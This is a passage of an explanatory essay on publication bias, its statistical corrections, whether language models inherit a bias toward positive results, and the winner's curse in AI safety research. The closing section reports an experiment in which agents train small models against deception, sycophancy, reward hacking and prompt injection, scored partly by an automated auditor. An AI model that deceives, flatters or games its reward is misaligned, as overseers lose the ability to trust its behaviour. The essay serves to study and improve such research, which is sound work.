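Multiplying every publication chance by the same number doesn't change the formula, because the number cancels. The formula therefore depends only on the ratio of the publication chances, which is the recording ratio with a significant result counted as a success. Andrews and Kasy found two ways to estimate this ratio.

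One method for measuring publication bias uses replications, in which researchers repeat a published study with new participants. If the original and the replication are the same size and journals do not favor significant results, the two are interchangeable, so a significant original with a null replication should be as common as the reverse. If significant results are 30 times as likely to be published as null ones, the first pattern will be 30 times as common as the second. Using large replication projects in psychology and experimental economics, Andrews and Kasy estimated that this ratio is above 30 in both fields.

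The other method uses only published studies of different sizes. Without selection, the results of small studies should look like those of large ones with more noise added, so departures from that pattern are evidence of selection. The method gave similar answers for psychology and economics. In research on minimum wages, studies that found a significant loss of jobs were about 3 times as likely to be published as null results. For mass treatment of children for worms, null results seemed more likely to be included, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no selection.

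The method based on study size assumes that large and small studies examine effects of the same size, and that publication depends only on z. The second assumption fails if editors prefer surprising topics. A model also needs some published null results, because with almost none it has to estimate a tiny p(x) from a handful of cases. Estimates of lost manuscripts have a similar limit, since they cannot count works that had no chance of surviving.

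### Averaging over the corrections

A researcher who does not know how the filter works can run many models and weight them by how well each predicts the data, as robust Bayesian meta-analysis (RoBMA) does. According to *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* (2026), RoBMA's full version combines 36 models. They cover every combination of whether the model includes an effect, whether it allows the true effect to differ between studies, and which of nine approaches it takes to publication bias. One of the nine assumes no publication bias, six use different selection models, one uses PET and one uses PEESE.

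The same paper applied RoBMA to experiments on precognition, the supposed ability to sense future events. An ordinary meta-analysis finds overwhelming evidence that precognition exists, but that evidence largely disappears once the analysis allows for publication bias.

Bartoš, Maier and colleagues (2022), in *Footprint of publication selection bias on meta-analyses*, applied RoBMA to more than 68,000 meta-analyses, starting each from even odds that an effect exists. The table shows the median probability of an effect before and after correction, and by what factor the average uncorrected effect was too large, assuming the effect is real.

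| Field | Meta-analyses | Before | After | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 327 | 99.9% | 29.7% | 2.2 times |
| Environmental sciences | 199 | 99.8% | 70.7% | 1.8 times |
| Psychology | 605 | 98.9% | 55.7% | 1.4 times |
| Medicine | 67,386 | 38.0% | 29.7% | 1.6 times |

The probability of 29.7% in economics is only mild evidence against an effect, because the starting probability was 50%. It does not mean that 70% of the field's effects are unreal. Economics also has far more estimates per meta-analysis than the other fields, which magnifies the drop. Medicine looks best partly because trials have to be registered, and partly because its meta-analyses also cover outcomes such as side effects, where researchers have less reason to hope for a significant result. Bartoš, Maier and colleagues caution that real differences between studies can produce the same patterns as publication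 bias.

### How well the corrections work

Statisticians usually test corrections on simulated studies, where they know the true effect. People who invent a method often design the simulation that tests it, so they can easily choose conditions that favour it. In *Living Synthetic Benchmarks*, Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe (2025) tried to avoid this by running the available methods on four sets of simulations from earlier research.

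Almost all the methods reported effects far too often when none existed. On average, they were almost as likely to report a significant corrected effect when there was none as when there was one, so a positive result was very weak evidence of a real effect. A negative result was more informative. RoBMA was the only exception for positive results. Bartoš helped develop RoBMA, which is a reason for caution, although the simulation designs are older than the method.

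Tests on real research are rarer because the true answer is usually unknown. Trials of antidepressants are an exception, since researchers have recovered unpublished results from regulators and drug companies. *External anchors reveal target-population effects hidden by published clinical-trial evidence* (2026) compares 71 published results (average effect 0.36) with 12 recovered ones (average 0.19). Its method used only the published results and produced a corrected estimate between the two averages. The range around that estimate included 0.248, the figure for all the trials together.

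That is encouraging, but the target is uncertain, because a simpler calculation on the same 83 results gives 0.285. Publication bias in antidepressant trials is also fairly mild. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* reports that about 98% of positive trials and 48% of negative ones were published, a recording ratio of 2. A ratio of 30 is much harder to correct for.

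Comparisons with large replications have been less encouraging. In 2020, Amanda Kvarven, Eirik Strømland and Magnus Johannesson matched 15 meta-analyses in psychology with preregistered replications of the same effects by many laboratories. The replication researchers had published their plans before collecting data, and they reported their results whatever they were. The effects in the meta-analyses were almost three times as large on average, and three correction methods did not substantially improve the estimates. Publication bias may not explain the whole gap, because a meta-analysis averages many versions of an effect, some of which may work better than the one version a replication tests.

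The methods give different answers on the same data because they assume different causes for the same pattern. Suppose ten small trials of a therapy report large effects and two big trials report small ones. PET-PEESE treats the difference as exaggeration in the small trials and gives an estimate close to zero. If the small trials have very low p-values, p-curve treats them as good evidence and gives a large estimate. If the small trials used longer courses of therapy, p-curve's estimate is closer to the true effect of long courses, and PET-PEESE's may be closer to the true effect of the shorter courses used in the big trials. No calculation on the twelve estimates can show which explanation is right, but reading the trial reports might.

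For this reason, a 2016 review, summarised in *An overview of meta-analytic methods for economic research* (2024), advises against using a selection model to produce a single corrected number. It recommends trying several forms and degrees of publication bias to see how much the answer changes. Similarly, when Wald could not assume a constant chance of survival, he calculated limits instead.

### Registering studies in advance

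If null results are kept in the record, nobody has to guess them later. US law requires sponsors of drug trials to register them on a public website and post the results within a year of finishing. Even if a sponsor never posts the results, other people know that the trial took place. In the terms used earlier, registration turns truncation into censoring, and Andrews and Kasy show that their formula can be extended to use the extra information.

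Registration alone does not make researchers publish null results or journals accept them. Among the political science articles that Briggs and colleagues studied, 6.3% of the preregistered ones reported only null results in the abstract, compared with 1.7% of all articles. Still, 93% of the preregistered articles reported a significant result. Researchers who preregister may differ from those who don't, so requiring everyone to do it might have a smaller effect.

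Registered Reports go further by having the journal decide whether to publish before the study is run. Researchers submit their question, methods and planned analysis. If reviewers approve, the journal promises to publish the article whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan. They can add unplanned analyses but have to label them. This addresses both the file drawer and selective analysis. The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals have since adopted it, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*.

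In *Registered reports*, Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019) found that the parapsychologist Martin Johnson had already started a similar system of advance review at the *European Journal of Parapsychology* in the mid-1970s. They compared articles published there over 17 years with and without advance review, and found circumstantial evidence that advance review reduced questionable research practices.

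In the best-known study of the modern format, Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens (2021) compared Registered Reports in psychology with ordinary articles and checked whether the first hypothesis in each was supported. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, matched each Registered Report with two ordinary articles from the same journal and period, and counted every hypothesis. *Preregistration in practice* describes two further studies, by Schäfer and Schwarz and by Toth and colleagues, which combined Registered Reports with other preregistered articles.

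| Comparison | Positive results in ordinary articles | Positive results in Registered Reports or preregistered articles |
|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | 96% | 44% |
| O'Mahony | 78% | 46% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | 79% | 64% |
| Toth and colleagues | 66% | 48% |

O'Mahony's figures include partly supported hypotheses. The gap between ordinary articles and Registered Reports is smaller in her study mainly because a smaller share of the hypotheses in ordinary articles was supported than in Scheel's. Researchers writing ordinary articles may put a successful hypothesis first, which would raise Scheel's figure, and journals that offer Registered Reports may hold all their authors to higher standards. In both studies, the people who classified the hypotheses knew which kind of article they were reading, so their expectations could have influenced their classifications.

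### Whether Registered Reports test different hypotheses

None of these researchers randomly assigned studies to a format. A guarantee of publication is most valuable to someone who expects a null result, so authors may choose Registered Reports for their riskier ideas or for replications of findings they doubt. If so, some of the difference in positive results would come from the hypotheses rather than the removal of bias.

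Replications do not explain much of it. Leaving them out raises the share of positive results in Scheel's Registered Reports only to about 50%. Riskier new ideas could explain more, and a short calculation shows how much. The expected share of positive results in an unbiased record is

share of true hypotheses × power + share of false hypotheses × 0.05

With a power of 90%, higher than most studies achieve, 44% positive results would mean that about 46% of the hypotheses in Registered Reports were true. If researchers chose safer hypotheses for ordinary articles, and 75% of those were true, an unbiased record would show 69% positive results. On these assumptions, the choice of hypotheses explains almost half of the gap between 96% and 44%, and bias explains the rest. Even if every hypothesis in the ordinary articles were true, only 90% of the results should be positive, so the choice of hypotheses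 cannot fully explain the 96%.

The share of tested hypotheses that are true also affects what failed replications mean. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 published psychology studies. Significant results appeared in 97% of the originals, but only 36% of those were significant again. Almudevar and Almudevar (2026), in *Reproducibility and Statistical Methodology*, argue that sound research can produce a rate that low if it tests many hypotheses that are unlikely to be true. They calculate that about 44% of significant findings would replicate if only 5% of hypotheses were true and power were 90%.

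Their argument doesn't depend on faulty analysis, but it does require a huge number of unpublished null results. If 5% of hypotheses are true, more than 90% of all tests give null results, so journals in which 97% of studies are significant must be leaving out almost all of those null results.

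## Whether language models expect too many positive results

Lee argues that language models have inherited the scientific literature's bias towards positive results. If so, they should overestimate how often experiments succeed and may misjudge which research is worth doing. Lee proposes two experiments that could test this but doesn't report results from either.

The main experiment would use 200 to 500 finished trials from ClinicalTrials.gov, a US registry. Researchers would show several models what a trial's organisers knew at the start, such as the drug, the disease and the design, and ask how likely the trial was to succeed. The other experiment would add records of related trials to the prompt, to test whether including failures improves the forecasts. Lee expects that adding only successes would make the forecasts worse.

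Lee also predicts that models will give high chances of success to trials that failed. That would prove little by itself, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives failures a substantial chance of success. Suppose a forecaster gives half of the trials a 70% chance and the other half a 30% chance, and 70% of the first group and 30% of the second succeed. The trials that failed had an average forecast of 42%. A better test of optimism compares the average forecast for all the trials with the share that succeeded.

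Lee's main measure of accuracy, the AUC, cannot show whether forecasts are too optimistic. It is the chance that a forecaster ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, and adding ten percentage points to every forecast does not change the ranking.

### Hypotheses that predict no effect

The largest body of evidence concerns the hypotheses that models propose. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 language models with working scientists. The researchers collected 121,640 recent preprints (articles posted online before peer review), mostly in biology and medicine. For each preprint, they used a language model to extract the hypotheses and write a neutral summary of the background, ending with the research question. The 26 models saw only this summary, and each proposed as many hypotheses as the preprint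 had.

Bao and colleagues then counted what they call substantive null hypotheses, in which the researcher predicts that an effect is absent. They did not count the formal "no difference" hypothesis that accompanies every statistical test. In one of their examples, social scientists predicted that changing the political mix of people's social media feeds for six months would not change how much they disliked the opposing party, reasoning that this dislike comes from stable identities. GPT-4o proposed that seeing more opposing content would reduce the dislike. o3 proposed that it would reduce the dislike among weak partisans and increase it among strong ones.

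Scientists proposed a substantive null hypothesis in only 0.8% of papers, but every model did so less often, and nearly all of them in fewer than 0.4%. Models were more likely to propose a null when the scientists had, but in 90.6% of those cases no model did. The gap remained when the models could search the web or read the paper's introduction. It also appeared with journal articles from 2026, which were very unlikely to be in any model's training corpus. Scientists proposed a null in about 1.0% of those articles, and no model did so in more than 0.35%.

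These percentages are all small, so the gap affects fewer than one paper in a hundred. Some of the gap may also come from how the comparison was made. Bao and colleagues asked the models for "publishable" hypotheses, and a model that had learned what journals prefer would be right to avoid predicting null results. The scientists also had preliminary results that the models did not. Some of them may have found no effect first and then presented that as their prediction, a practice Bao and colleagues acknowledge is common.

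Bao and colleagues also asked the preprints' authors to rate five of the models' hypotheses each for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and their own willingness to pursue them. They received 25,139 usable sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists. These ratings, which were not used in the count of null hypotheses, give some idea of how scientists might respond to a model's suggestions. Scientists were most willing to pursue hypotheses that seemed probable and resembled their own work, so they may pass over some of the surprising ideas that models do propose. All of them knew that the hypotheses came from AI, which may have affected their ratings.

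As raters, language models gave almost every idea a score in the upper middle of the scale, including weak ideas that the scientists rated harshly. Asking them to use the lowest and highest scores made little difference. This leniency fits Lee's prediction better than the shortage of null hypotheses does. But the models rarely gave top scores either, so they may have been avoiding extremes rather than expecting success.

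Among 39 million papers in medicine and social science, the share of abstracts with no null statement had been falling for years, but it rose after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Bao and colleagues suggest that this could become a loop, in which models trained on few null results help researchers produce still fewer. Their data cannot show that AI caused the change. Researchers may have moved towards questions with very large datasets, which give fewer non-significant results. AI editing alone probably didn't cause the rise, because the share of null statements stayed the same when the team had a model polish 100,000 older abstracts.

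### Sycophancy as a rival explanation

If models avoid null hypotheses, one obvious possible cause is the file drawer problem, in which null results go unpublished. Another is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, which post-training can encourage.

Bao and colleagues compared three base models, which have learned from a corpus but have had no post-training, with their post-trained versions. If post-training caused the shortage of null hypotheses, the base models should propose many more of them. Two of the three did. Ministral-3B proposed 91% fewer nulls after post-training and Qwen3-4B proposed 71% fewer, but OLMo-3-7B proposed 3% more.

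The OLMo result is evidence that sycophancy is not the whole cause. Post-training did not reduce that model's null hypotheses, so any shortage must already have existed in the base model. A lack of null results in the training corpus could explain such a shortage, but so could other features of the corpus.

Post-training could still play a large role in the other two models. If the post-trained Qwen model proposed a null for 0.3% of the questions, its base version would have done so for about 1%, the same rate as the scientists, and post-training could account for the entire gap. With only three small models, it is hard to say which result is typical.

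Even where post-training reduces null hypotheses, sycophancy may not be the reason. Post-training also teaches models to follow instructions, and these models had instructions to propose something publishable. The prompts did not state what the researcher hoped to find, so there was little for a model to agree with, though some questions hinted at it, such as one asking how doctors could effectively clear the tumour cells that remain after chemotherapy. Two people checked 300 of the summaries for hints about the authors' hypotheses. One judged 92% free of hints and the other 82%, and nearly all the summaries they flagged had questions of this kind.

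### Simulated experiments

Some researchers now use language models in place of human participants, describing a person and an experiment to the model and asking how that person would respond. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) repeated 156 published psychology and management experiments this way, using GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. The models reproduced 73–81% of the main effects. But when the original study had found no significant effect, the models produced a significant one 68–83% of the time.

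The simulated effects were also about two to three times as large as the human ones. Cui and colleagues measured both with Fisher's Z, a rescaled correlation. A correlation of 0.2 would rise to 0.38 if its Z doubled and to 0.54 if its Z tripled.

Missing null results explain only part of this, although it at first appears to be what Lee's hypothesis predicts. A model that had perfectly learned the inflated effects in journals would reproduce them at their published size. The simulated effects were two to three times larger than the published ones, so something else must have inflated them further.

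One likely cause is that a model's simulated participants differ less from one another than real people do. Cui and colleagues note that the simulated results had narrower confidence intervals, which suggests less noise. Suppose a treatment raises people's ratings by half a point and the ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, so the standardised effect is 0.2. If a model predicts the same rise but its ratings have a standard deviation of only 1 point, the standardised effect is 0.5. With 50 participants per group, the chance of a significant positive result is 17% in the human experiment and about 70% in the simulated one.

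In this example, the model is right about the average change, and the human experiment was too small to detect it. Some of the original null results that Cui and colleagues tested may also have come from experiments that were too small. Others were presumably correct, and for those the models produced effects that do not exist.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study by Hewitt and colleagues of 70 survey experiments, in which models also overestimated the effects found in people. Those experiments were preregistered, which makes them a better basis for comparison than ordinary published studies.

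Hullman and colleagues also explain why a model whose answers match the results of past experiments may not match people's answers in a new one. The model may have memorised the published results, or it may make systematic errors that happened not to matter in the earlier experiments. They recommend that researchers also ask some real people the same questions, measure how far off the model's answers are, and correct the simulated results for that error.

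Newer models do not always exaggerate. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) used data from 522 people who had rated the accuracy of political headlines. Some of them also saw an AI system's verdict on each headline. The table shows how much of the variation in ratings the verdicts explained, after setting aside the variation explained by political affiliation.

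| Participants | Variation explained by the AI verdicts |
|---|---|
| People | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.2% |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 16.8% |

GPT-5.2 came close to the human figure, Gemma fell below it, and Llama exceeded it more than fiftyfold. All three presumably learned from corpora that lack many null results, so the corpus alone is unlikely to explain the differences. But this was a single experiment in which people did show an effect, so it doesn't test whether GPT-5.2 would produce effects where people show none.

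### Research ideas before and after testing

A model might also propose ideas that sound better than they turn out to be. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested this in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* with 43 research ideas about language models, 19 written by human experts and 24 by a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They randomly assigned the ideas to researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours each carrying them out and writing up the results. Reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from then scored the finished projects from 1 to 10. The team compared these scores with the ones reviewers had given the ideas before they were carried out.

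| Score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas started with significantly higher scores than the human ideas on all four measures, and their scores then fell significantly more on each. They finished below the human ideas, but the final differences were not significant when Si and colleagues counted each idea once. Most became significant when they counted each of the 181 reviews separately, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because reviews of the same project are not independent.

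People scored the ideas both before and after, so the experiment shows that human experts overrated the model's ideas. It didn't measure how well the model expected its ideas to work, so it doesn't show whether the model overrated them too. Missing failures could still have contributed, because a model trained on published papers can learn how a successful idea sounds, while an experienced researcher also remembers similar ideas that failed and were never published. Nobody has tested that explanation, and much stronger models have since replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

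Of the 66 researchers who signed up for the experiment, 23 did not finish. According to Si and colleagues, one stopped because the idea was too vague, and the rest left for personal reasons. If some of them actually quit because their projects were hopeless, the final scores would be too high.

### Forecasts that were too low

Direct tests of forecasting give different results. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to judge thousands of biological hypotheses, for example that a certain drug makes a certain gene less active in one type of cancer cell. Real experiments had tested every hypothesis. The models did not see those results, but they saw up to 16 from other experiments, some closely related and some not. The researchers chose the hypotheses so that the experiments supported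 exactly half of them.

Both models gave probabilities that were too low on average. They told likely hypotheses from unlikely ones fairly well, with AUCs of about 0.75 and 0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But their probabilities were so far off that the models did not score significantly better than a forecaster who answered 50% every time. If the models had simply absorbed the success rate of published papers, their probabilities should have been too high.

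The 50% rate was artificial, however. Drugs leave most genes in a cell largely unchanged, so most randomly chosen hypotheses of this kind would be false. A model whose estimates reflected this would give low probabilities, accurate for biology in general but too low for this test. Telling the models to start from a probability of 50% improved their calibration only modestly, so the unusual base rate may not be the full explanation.

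The models also changed their forecasts too much in response to each new result. If a literature search finds only positive results, even a model that starts out too pessimistic could end up far too confident. Suppose a hypothesis starts with odds of 1 to 4, and each of four positive results should double the odds. The final odds should be 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. A model that quadruples the odds each time will reach 64 to 1, or 98%.

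Igoe and colleagues largely corrected the low forecasts in a smaller model by training it on tens of thousands of similar cases, half of them failures, and rewarding accurate probabilities. The model's average forecast moved close to 50%. When they trained a version on two of their three areas of biology and tested it on the third, its probabilities stayed at about the right level, but it lost much of its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones. They note that all three areas had the same artificial 50% rate, which may be why the probabilities stayed at that level in the third area.

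Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, ran an experiment similar to the clinical trial experiment Lee had proposed. Fezzi gave four models the designs of 675 Phase 3 cancer trials, the large trials that usually come before a drug's approval, and asked how likely each trial was to run to completion. The average forecasts were all below the actual completion rate of 75.4%: 65.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, 67.3% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 69.4% for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 71.4% for GPT-5.5.

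Many completed trials show that the drug is no better than the alternative, and many trials of promising drugs stop for reasons unrelated to whether the drug works. Among 434 stopped trials in Fezzi's wider sample, the stated reason concerned whether the treatment worked in only 15.7%, trouble recruiting patients in 28.1%, and business, funding or administrative matters in 16.6%. A model could predict that almost every cancer drug works and still forecast too few completions if it also predicted poor recruitment.

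The 675 trials are also a selected sample, because Fezzi included only trials with posted results. The sample contained no trials withdrawn before their first patient joined, since those have no results to post. Organisers who stop a trial early may also be less likely to post results than those who finish. If so, the true completion rate for all trials is below 75.4%, and the models' forecasts were less pessimistic than they look. Fezzi also collected 136 newer trials without requiring posted results, and about 74% of those were completed. That suggests requiring posted results had only a small effect on the completion rate, but the newer trials differed in other ways, and that sample also excluded withdrawn trials.

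Faulty recall may explain some of the pessimism. Even without a trial's title, the models could give the exact registry number for 43–69% of the trials, so many were clearly in their training data. But 30–53% of the trials they recalled as stopped, depending on the model, had actually been completed. Perhaps cancelled trials attract more news coverage than those that run as planned, in which case the recording ratio would favour failures here.

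Barkan and colleagues found that models were overconfident about their own programming work, but most of the models in VCBench picked too few successful founders. A single bias towards success would not produce both results.

### The null result gap

Some writers have tried to calculate how much harm missing null results could do. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) discusses "AI scientist" systems, which search the literature, propose hypotheses, run experiments or simulations, and write and review papers. Such a system could revive an idea that has already failed in tests. Chauhan's example is ego depletion, the theory that self-control is a resource people can use up. Early studies supported it, but a large multi-laboratory replication found little evidence for it. A system that retrieved only the early studies might propose new treatments based on the theory.

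Chauhan defines the "null result gap" as a difference between two probabilities:

gap = P(presented as positive | published) − P(true | published)

Chauhan assumes that the psychology literature presents 92% of its hypotheses as successful, then subtracts the 36% replication rate that the Open Science Collaboration found, which gives a gap of 0.56. This treats a failed replication as proof that the hypothesis is false, although a replication can miss a real effect. Replacing the assumed 92% with the 97% of the original studies that had significant results would give a gap of 0.61.

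The gap measures how far the share of published hypotheses presented as successful exceeds the share that are correct. Despite its name, it does not measure how many null results are missing, because both probabilities refer only to published hypotheses. If a field has published 100 hypotheses, of which 92 were presented as successful and 36 were correct, its gap is 0.56 whether 10 or 10,000 null results remain unpublished. Missing null results are one cause of the gap, and p-hacking is another.

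Chauhan then assumes that an AI scientist multiplies the distortion by 1.4 when searching the literature, by 1.3 when writing a summary and by 1.2 during automated review, or by about 2.18 in total. Chauhan calls these figures first-order estimates and says they do not come from measurements of a working system.

Most of the evidence behind the multipliers is not about whether language models expect too many positive results. Chauhan bases the figure for literature searches partly on the gap in publication rates between strong and null results in the TESS experiments, but the 0.56 already partly reflects selective publication. The figure for summaries draws on research showing that models often make scientific claims sound more general than they are, which can happen even when no null results are left out. The figure for automated review draws on language models' tendency to prefer longer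 answers and the first of two answers. A preference for the first answer would favour positive findings only if they usually came first.

The calculation also guarantees that the distortion will grow, because Chauhan defines each multiplier as at least 1, which rules out a stage that reduces it. If a sceptical reviewer halved the distortion, the product would be 1.4 × 1.3 × 0.5 = 0.91, and the system would be slightly less biased than its source literature.

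Multiplying the gap itself does not work either. Chauhan gets 0.56 × 2.18 = 1.22 and explains that this is an index rather than a probability. But if 36% of the hypotheses are true, the gap cannot exceed 0.64 even when a system presents every hypothesis as successful, so a gap of 0.56 can grow by a factor of at most 1.14.

Multiplying the odds, as with the recording ratio, avoids this problem. A share of 92% means odds of 11.5 to 1, and multiplying them by 2.18 gives about 25 to 1, or 96%. The gap would then rise from 0.56 to 0.60. The literature is already so one-sided that an AI scientist could make it look only slightly more successful.

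Chauhan's product therefore illustrates how small biases could combine. Researchers could measure the real multipliers by giving a system a collection of studies with a known share of null results and counting the null results that remain after the search, after the summary and after the review.

### Three separate claims

These findings concern three claims that can be true or false independently, so they are not all evidence for one bias.

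The best-supported claim is that models propose few null hypotheses. This does not imply that they expect success, because people often propose hypotheses they think will probably fail. Lee notes that over 90% of the drugs that enter clinical trials are never approved. Companies still test drugs in the hope that they work, and few set out to show that a drug has no effect.

Models inflate effects in many simulated experiments, but not every model does. This inflation does not imply that they overestimate the chance of success. A model can exaggerate the size of a real effect just because its simulated participants are too alike.

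Lee claims that models overestimate the chance of success, and this claim has the least support. Testing it requires comparing forecast probabilities with actual results, and both studies that did so found that the forecasts were too low. But Igoe and colleagues used an artificial base rate, and Fezzi asked about completion, so neither study shows whether models overestimate how often new treatments work.

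A stronger test would have models forecast whether the treatment met its main goal in trials that finished after the models' training ended, including trials that never posted results. Lee also suggests comparing fields of medicine to see whether forecasts are most optimistic where journals leave out the most null results, since sycophancy should have a similar effect in every field.

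## What AI safety researchers learn about which interventions work

AI safety researchers also have to judge which interventions work. A safety intervention is a change to a language model, its training or its use, intended to reduce harmful behaviour. Researchers decide what to try next partly by looking at what has worked before, but failures can be missing from that record for three reasons. Researchers may not publish an intervention that failed. If they tried many versions, they may report only the best one. And companies generally release only models that passed their safety tests, so outsiders rarely see a model that an intervention failed to fix.

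### Failures that nobody publishes

Measuring how many studies go unpublished requires a list of the studies that researchers began, like the one TESS kept for survey experiments. Nobody seems to have published such a measurement for AI safety. Funders and fellowship programmes could make one, since they know which projects they paid for and could find out what became of each. For now, the best evidence comes from a neighbouring field and from small audits of published papers.

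*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed attempts to use machine learning to solve the equations that describe moving fluids. Conventional methods already solve these equations, so machine learning is useful only if it is faster or more accurate. Of the 82 articles they found that compared the two, 76 (93%) claimed that machine learning was better, four reported that it was worse, and two had similar or mixed results.

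Most of the claimed improvements came from unfair comparisons. A conventional method can run much faster at lower accuracy, so a fair test has to compare the two methods at equal accuracy or equal speed, and it has to use a conventional method that is efficient for the problem. Of the 76 articles, 60 (79%) broke at least one of these rules. When McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with a stronger conventional method, it beat machine learning in seven. They mostly chose highly cited articles on simpler problems, so the results might have been different for the other articles.

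Safety researchers can easily make the same mistake. Suppose a new training method cuts a model's harmful answers from 20% to 8%. If adding one sentence to the model's instructions would have cut them to 6%, the new method isn't worth using, even though its result looks like a success on its own.

Readers cannot tell from the 93% how many failures are missing, because weak baselines can produce successes even if researchers publish everything. The published record contains 76 successes and 6 failures, a ratio of about 13 to 1. If half of all attempts looked successful to the people who made them, successes must have been about 13 times as likely to be published as failures, but if weak baselines made nine in ten attempts look successful, 1.4 times as likely would be enough. McGreivy and Hakim also found signs of publication bias, but they could not count the unpublished attempts.

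*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot study of ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. None of the ten cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its central claim. With so few papers, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28%. Navaie classified the papers alone, and the measure misses replications done after a paper was published. Nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations seriously.

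Navaie also scored eight influential alignment papers on a longer checklist, and all eight got zero for full reporting. That item covers reporting null results, disclosing conflicts of interest and keeping a record of corrections, so a zero does not prove that anyone hid a null result. Navaie chose the papers as illustrations, and a second person checked only three of them.

Neither exercise counts studies that never became papers. If ten teams tried the same idea and only one published, the other nine teams' results would be missing even if the published paper reported every null result its team obtained.

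### The winner's curse

The winner's curse is the overestimate that comes from picking the best of many noisy results. Suppose a researcher tests 160 versions of an intervention, none of which has any effect, and each measured effect has a standard error of 2 percentage points. On average, the best version will appear to produce an improvement of about 2.7 standard errors, or more than 5 points. Someone who saw only that result would call it statistically significant.

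The overestimate grows slowly with the number of attempts. The best of 1,600 useless versions would score about 3.4 standard errors above zero. Noise in the scores matters more, as an example with interventions that do work shows. If the true effects and the errors both follow bell curves, then on average

winner's true effect = m + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (winner's score − m)

where m is the average true effect of all the versions, τ is the standard deviation of the true effects and σ is the standard error of each score. Suppose 160 versions reduce harmful answers by 20 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5. If the standard error is also 5, the winner will score about 39 but have a true effect of about 29. If the standard error is 2, it will score about 34 and have a true effect of about 32.

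In both cases, choosing the winner is sensible because it is much better than the average version. The mistake is to report the score that got it chosen. Retesting the winner on new questions gives an estimate that is right on average, however many versions the researcher discarded, because the errors in the new test did not influence the choice.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

The winner's curse matters more when software does the research, because AI agents can try hundreds of methods in a few days. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports an experiment at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The experiment covered ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models, such as deception and sycophancy. For each one, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel. An agent would propose a training method,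 train a model with it for about half an hour, receive a score and post the result on a forum the other agents could read.

The score measured how far each method moved the model from its untrained result (0%) to a perfect one (100%), averaged over three to five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The average was a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve one benchmark. The agents tried 44 to 221 methods for each kind of misbehaviour. The winning scores ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how someone measures success.

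Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that a winning score is too high because it is the best of roughly 150 noisy results. A rough estimate of the excess assumes four benchmarks of 200 questions each, on which the untrained model gets 50% right and the trained one about 60%. The trained model's score on each benchmark then has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, which is 7% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. Averaging over four benchmarks halves that to 3.5%, so the best of 160 equally good methods would seem to close about 9% more of the gap than it really does. The actual excess is probably smaller, because all the methods were tested on the same questions and so shared some of the same luck. An error of 9% would matter for the 26% on sycophancy but hardly at all for the 82% on deception.

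The researchers also ran a benchmark that the agents never saw and Petri, a test in which an AI auditor talks with the model and tries to make it misbehave.

| Test | Use in the experiment | Selection bias in the reported method's score |
|---|---|---|
| Main benchmarks | Ranking all the methods | Best of about 150 |
| Held-out benchmark | Choosing among the leading methods | Best of a few |
| Petri | Testing the chosen method | None |

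The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten kinds of misbehaviour. The winner's curse does not affect this comparison, because the researchers ranked the methods without using the held-out scores. They then used those scores to choose which of the leading methods to test further, which introduces a small bias. The best of three equally good methods scores about 0.8 standard errors too high on average. The researchers did not use Petri to make this choice, and it rated models trained with the chosen methods safer than the untrained models in almost every comparison.

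For two kinds of misbehaviour, Chen, Wen and Kirchner also ran Petri on lower-ranked methods. Petri scores run from 1 to 10, and a lower score means safer behaviour.

| Model | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Trained with a method near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Trained with a method a tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Trained with a method near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
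| Trained with the winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page. Almost all the improvement came between the bottom and the middle of the ranking. In the top half, the ranking may partly reflect luck, or the higher-ranked methods may have learned things that help on the benchmarks but not in conversation. Eight methods are too few to tell.

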